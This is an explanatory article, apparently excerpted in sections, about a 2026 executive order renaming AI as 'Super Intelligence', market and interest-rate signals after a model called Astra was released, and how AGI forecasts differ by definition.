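On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, Trump had argued that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake".

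The order's full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, defines the new term as the technologies that American law already calls artificial intelligence. The law covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people. A system therefore doesn't have to be more capable than people to qualify, and even a spam filter could count as superintelligence in a federal report. The order also asked the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition within 60 days.

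Usage was still mixed in early December. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found a State Department page that called a project its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times. California's governor has told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said Congress would use "SI" only for a large language model that had reached or was close to superintelligence. Readers of American government documents now have to check which meaning the writer intends.

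### What investors seem to expect

On the first trading day after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while shares in CoreWeave, a computing company closely tied to OpenAI, rose 15%. An analyst told Roytburg that the companies most dependent on OpenAI had gained because Astra put OpenAI back in the lead. If the analyst is right, investors were reacting to competition between companies rather than to the arrival of AGI.

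Halperin thinks real interest rates (rates after inflation) are a better guide than share prices. If people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save, and companies want to borrow more to invest. Both push rates up. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of economic growth adds about one point to real rates, so an economy growing at 10% a year would have real rates near 10%. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, and he attributes only part of that to AI spending. Astra's release made little difference to them.

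He also cites the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases. This may mean the models disappointed investors.

Interest rates are evidence about the growth investors expect, but they can't show whether Astra is AGI. A system could meet a demanding definition of AGI even if companies took years to put it to use, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Investors could also be wrong, as most of the forecasters in Todd's comparison were.

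### Forecasts under different definitions

These recent forecasts are about very different milestones.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks people typically can | Even odds by 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | A system with all the cognitive abilities people have | 2028 or 2029 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047 |
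| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | The same | Median of 2050 |

The Forecasting Research Institute published its results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Superforecasters are people with excellent records of predicting world events. The institute asked them and the AI experts to assume that the milestone would arrive this century, so the medians exclude the chance that it comes later or never.

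The institute's milestone is much harder to reach than Legg's. An AI that outperformed nine tenths of accountants, lawyers and programmers would still miss it if the best tenth of therapists were better than the AI. Because the milestone covers "every" occupation, its date depends on the one that takes AI longest. Legg's minimal AGI only has to match what people in general can do, so both forecasts could be right. Minimal AGI could arrive in 2028 even if AI took until 2050 to overtake the best professionals in the last occupation.

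The gap comes partly from the definitions and partly from who was asked and when. Legg and Hassabis both work at Google DeepMind, which is trying to build AGI, so they know the technology well but have reasons to be optimistic. The institute questioned its panel in April and May 2026, before Astra's release and the proofs that came in the following months. Finding out how much of the gap comes from the definitions would require asking the same people about both milestones on the same day.
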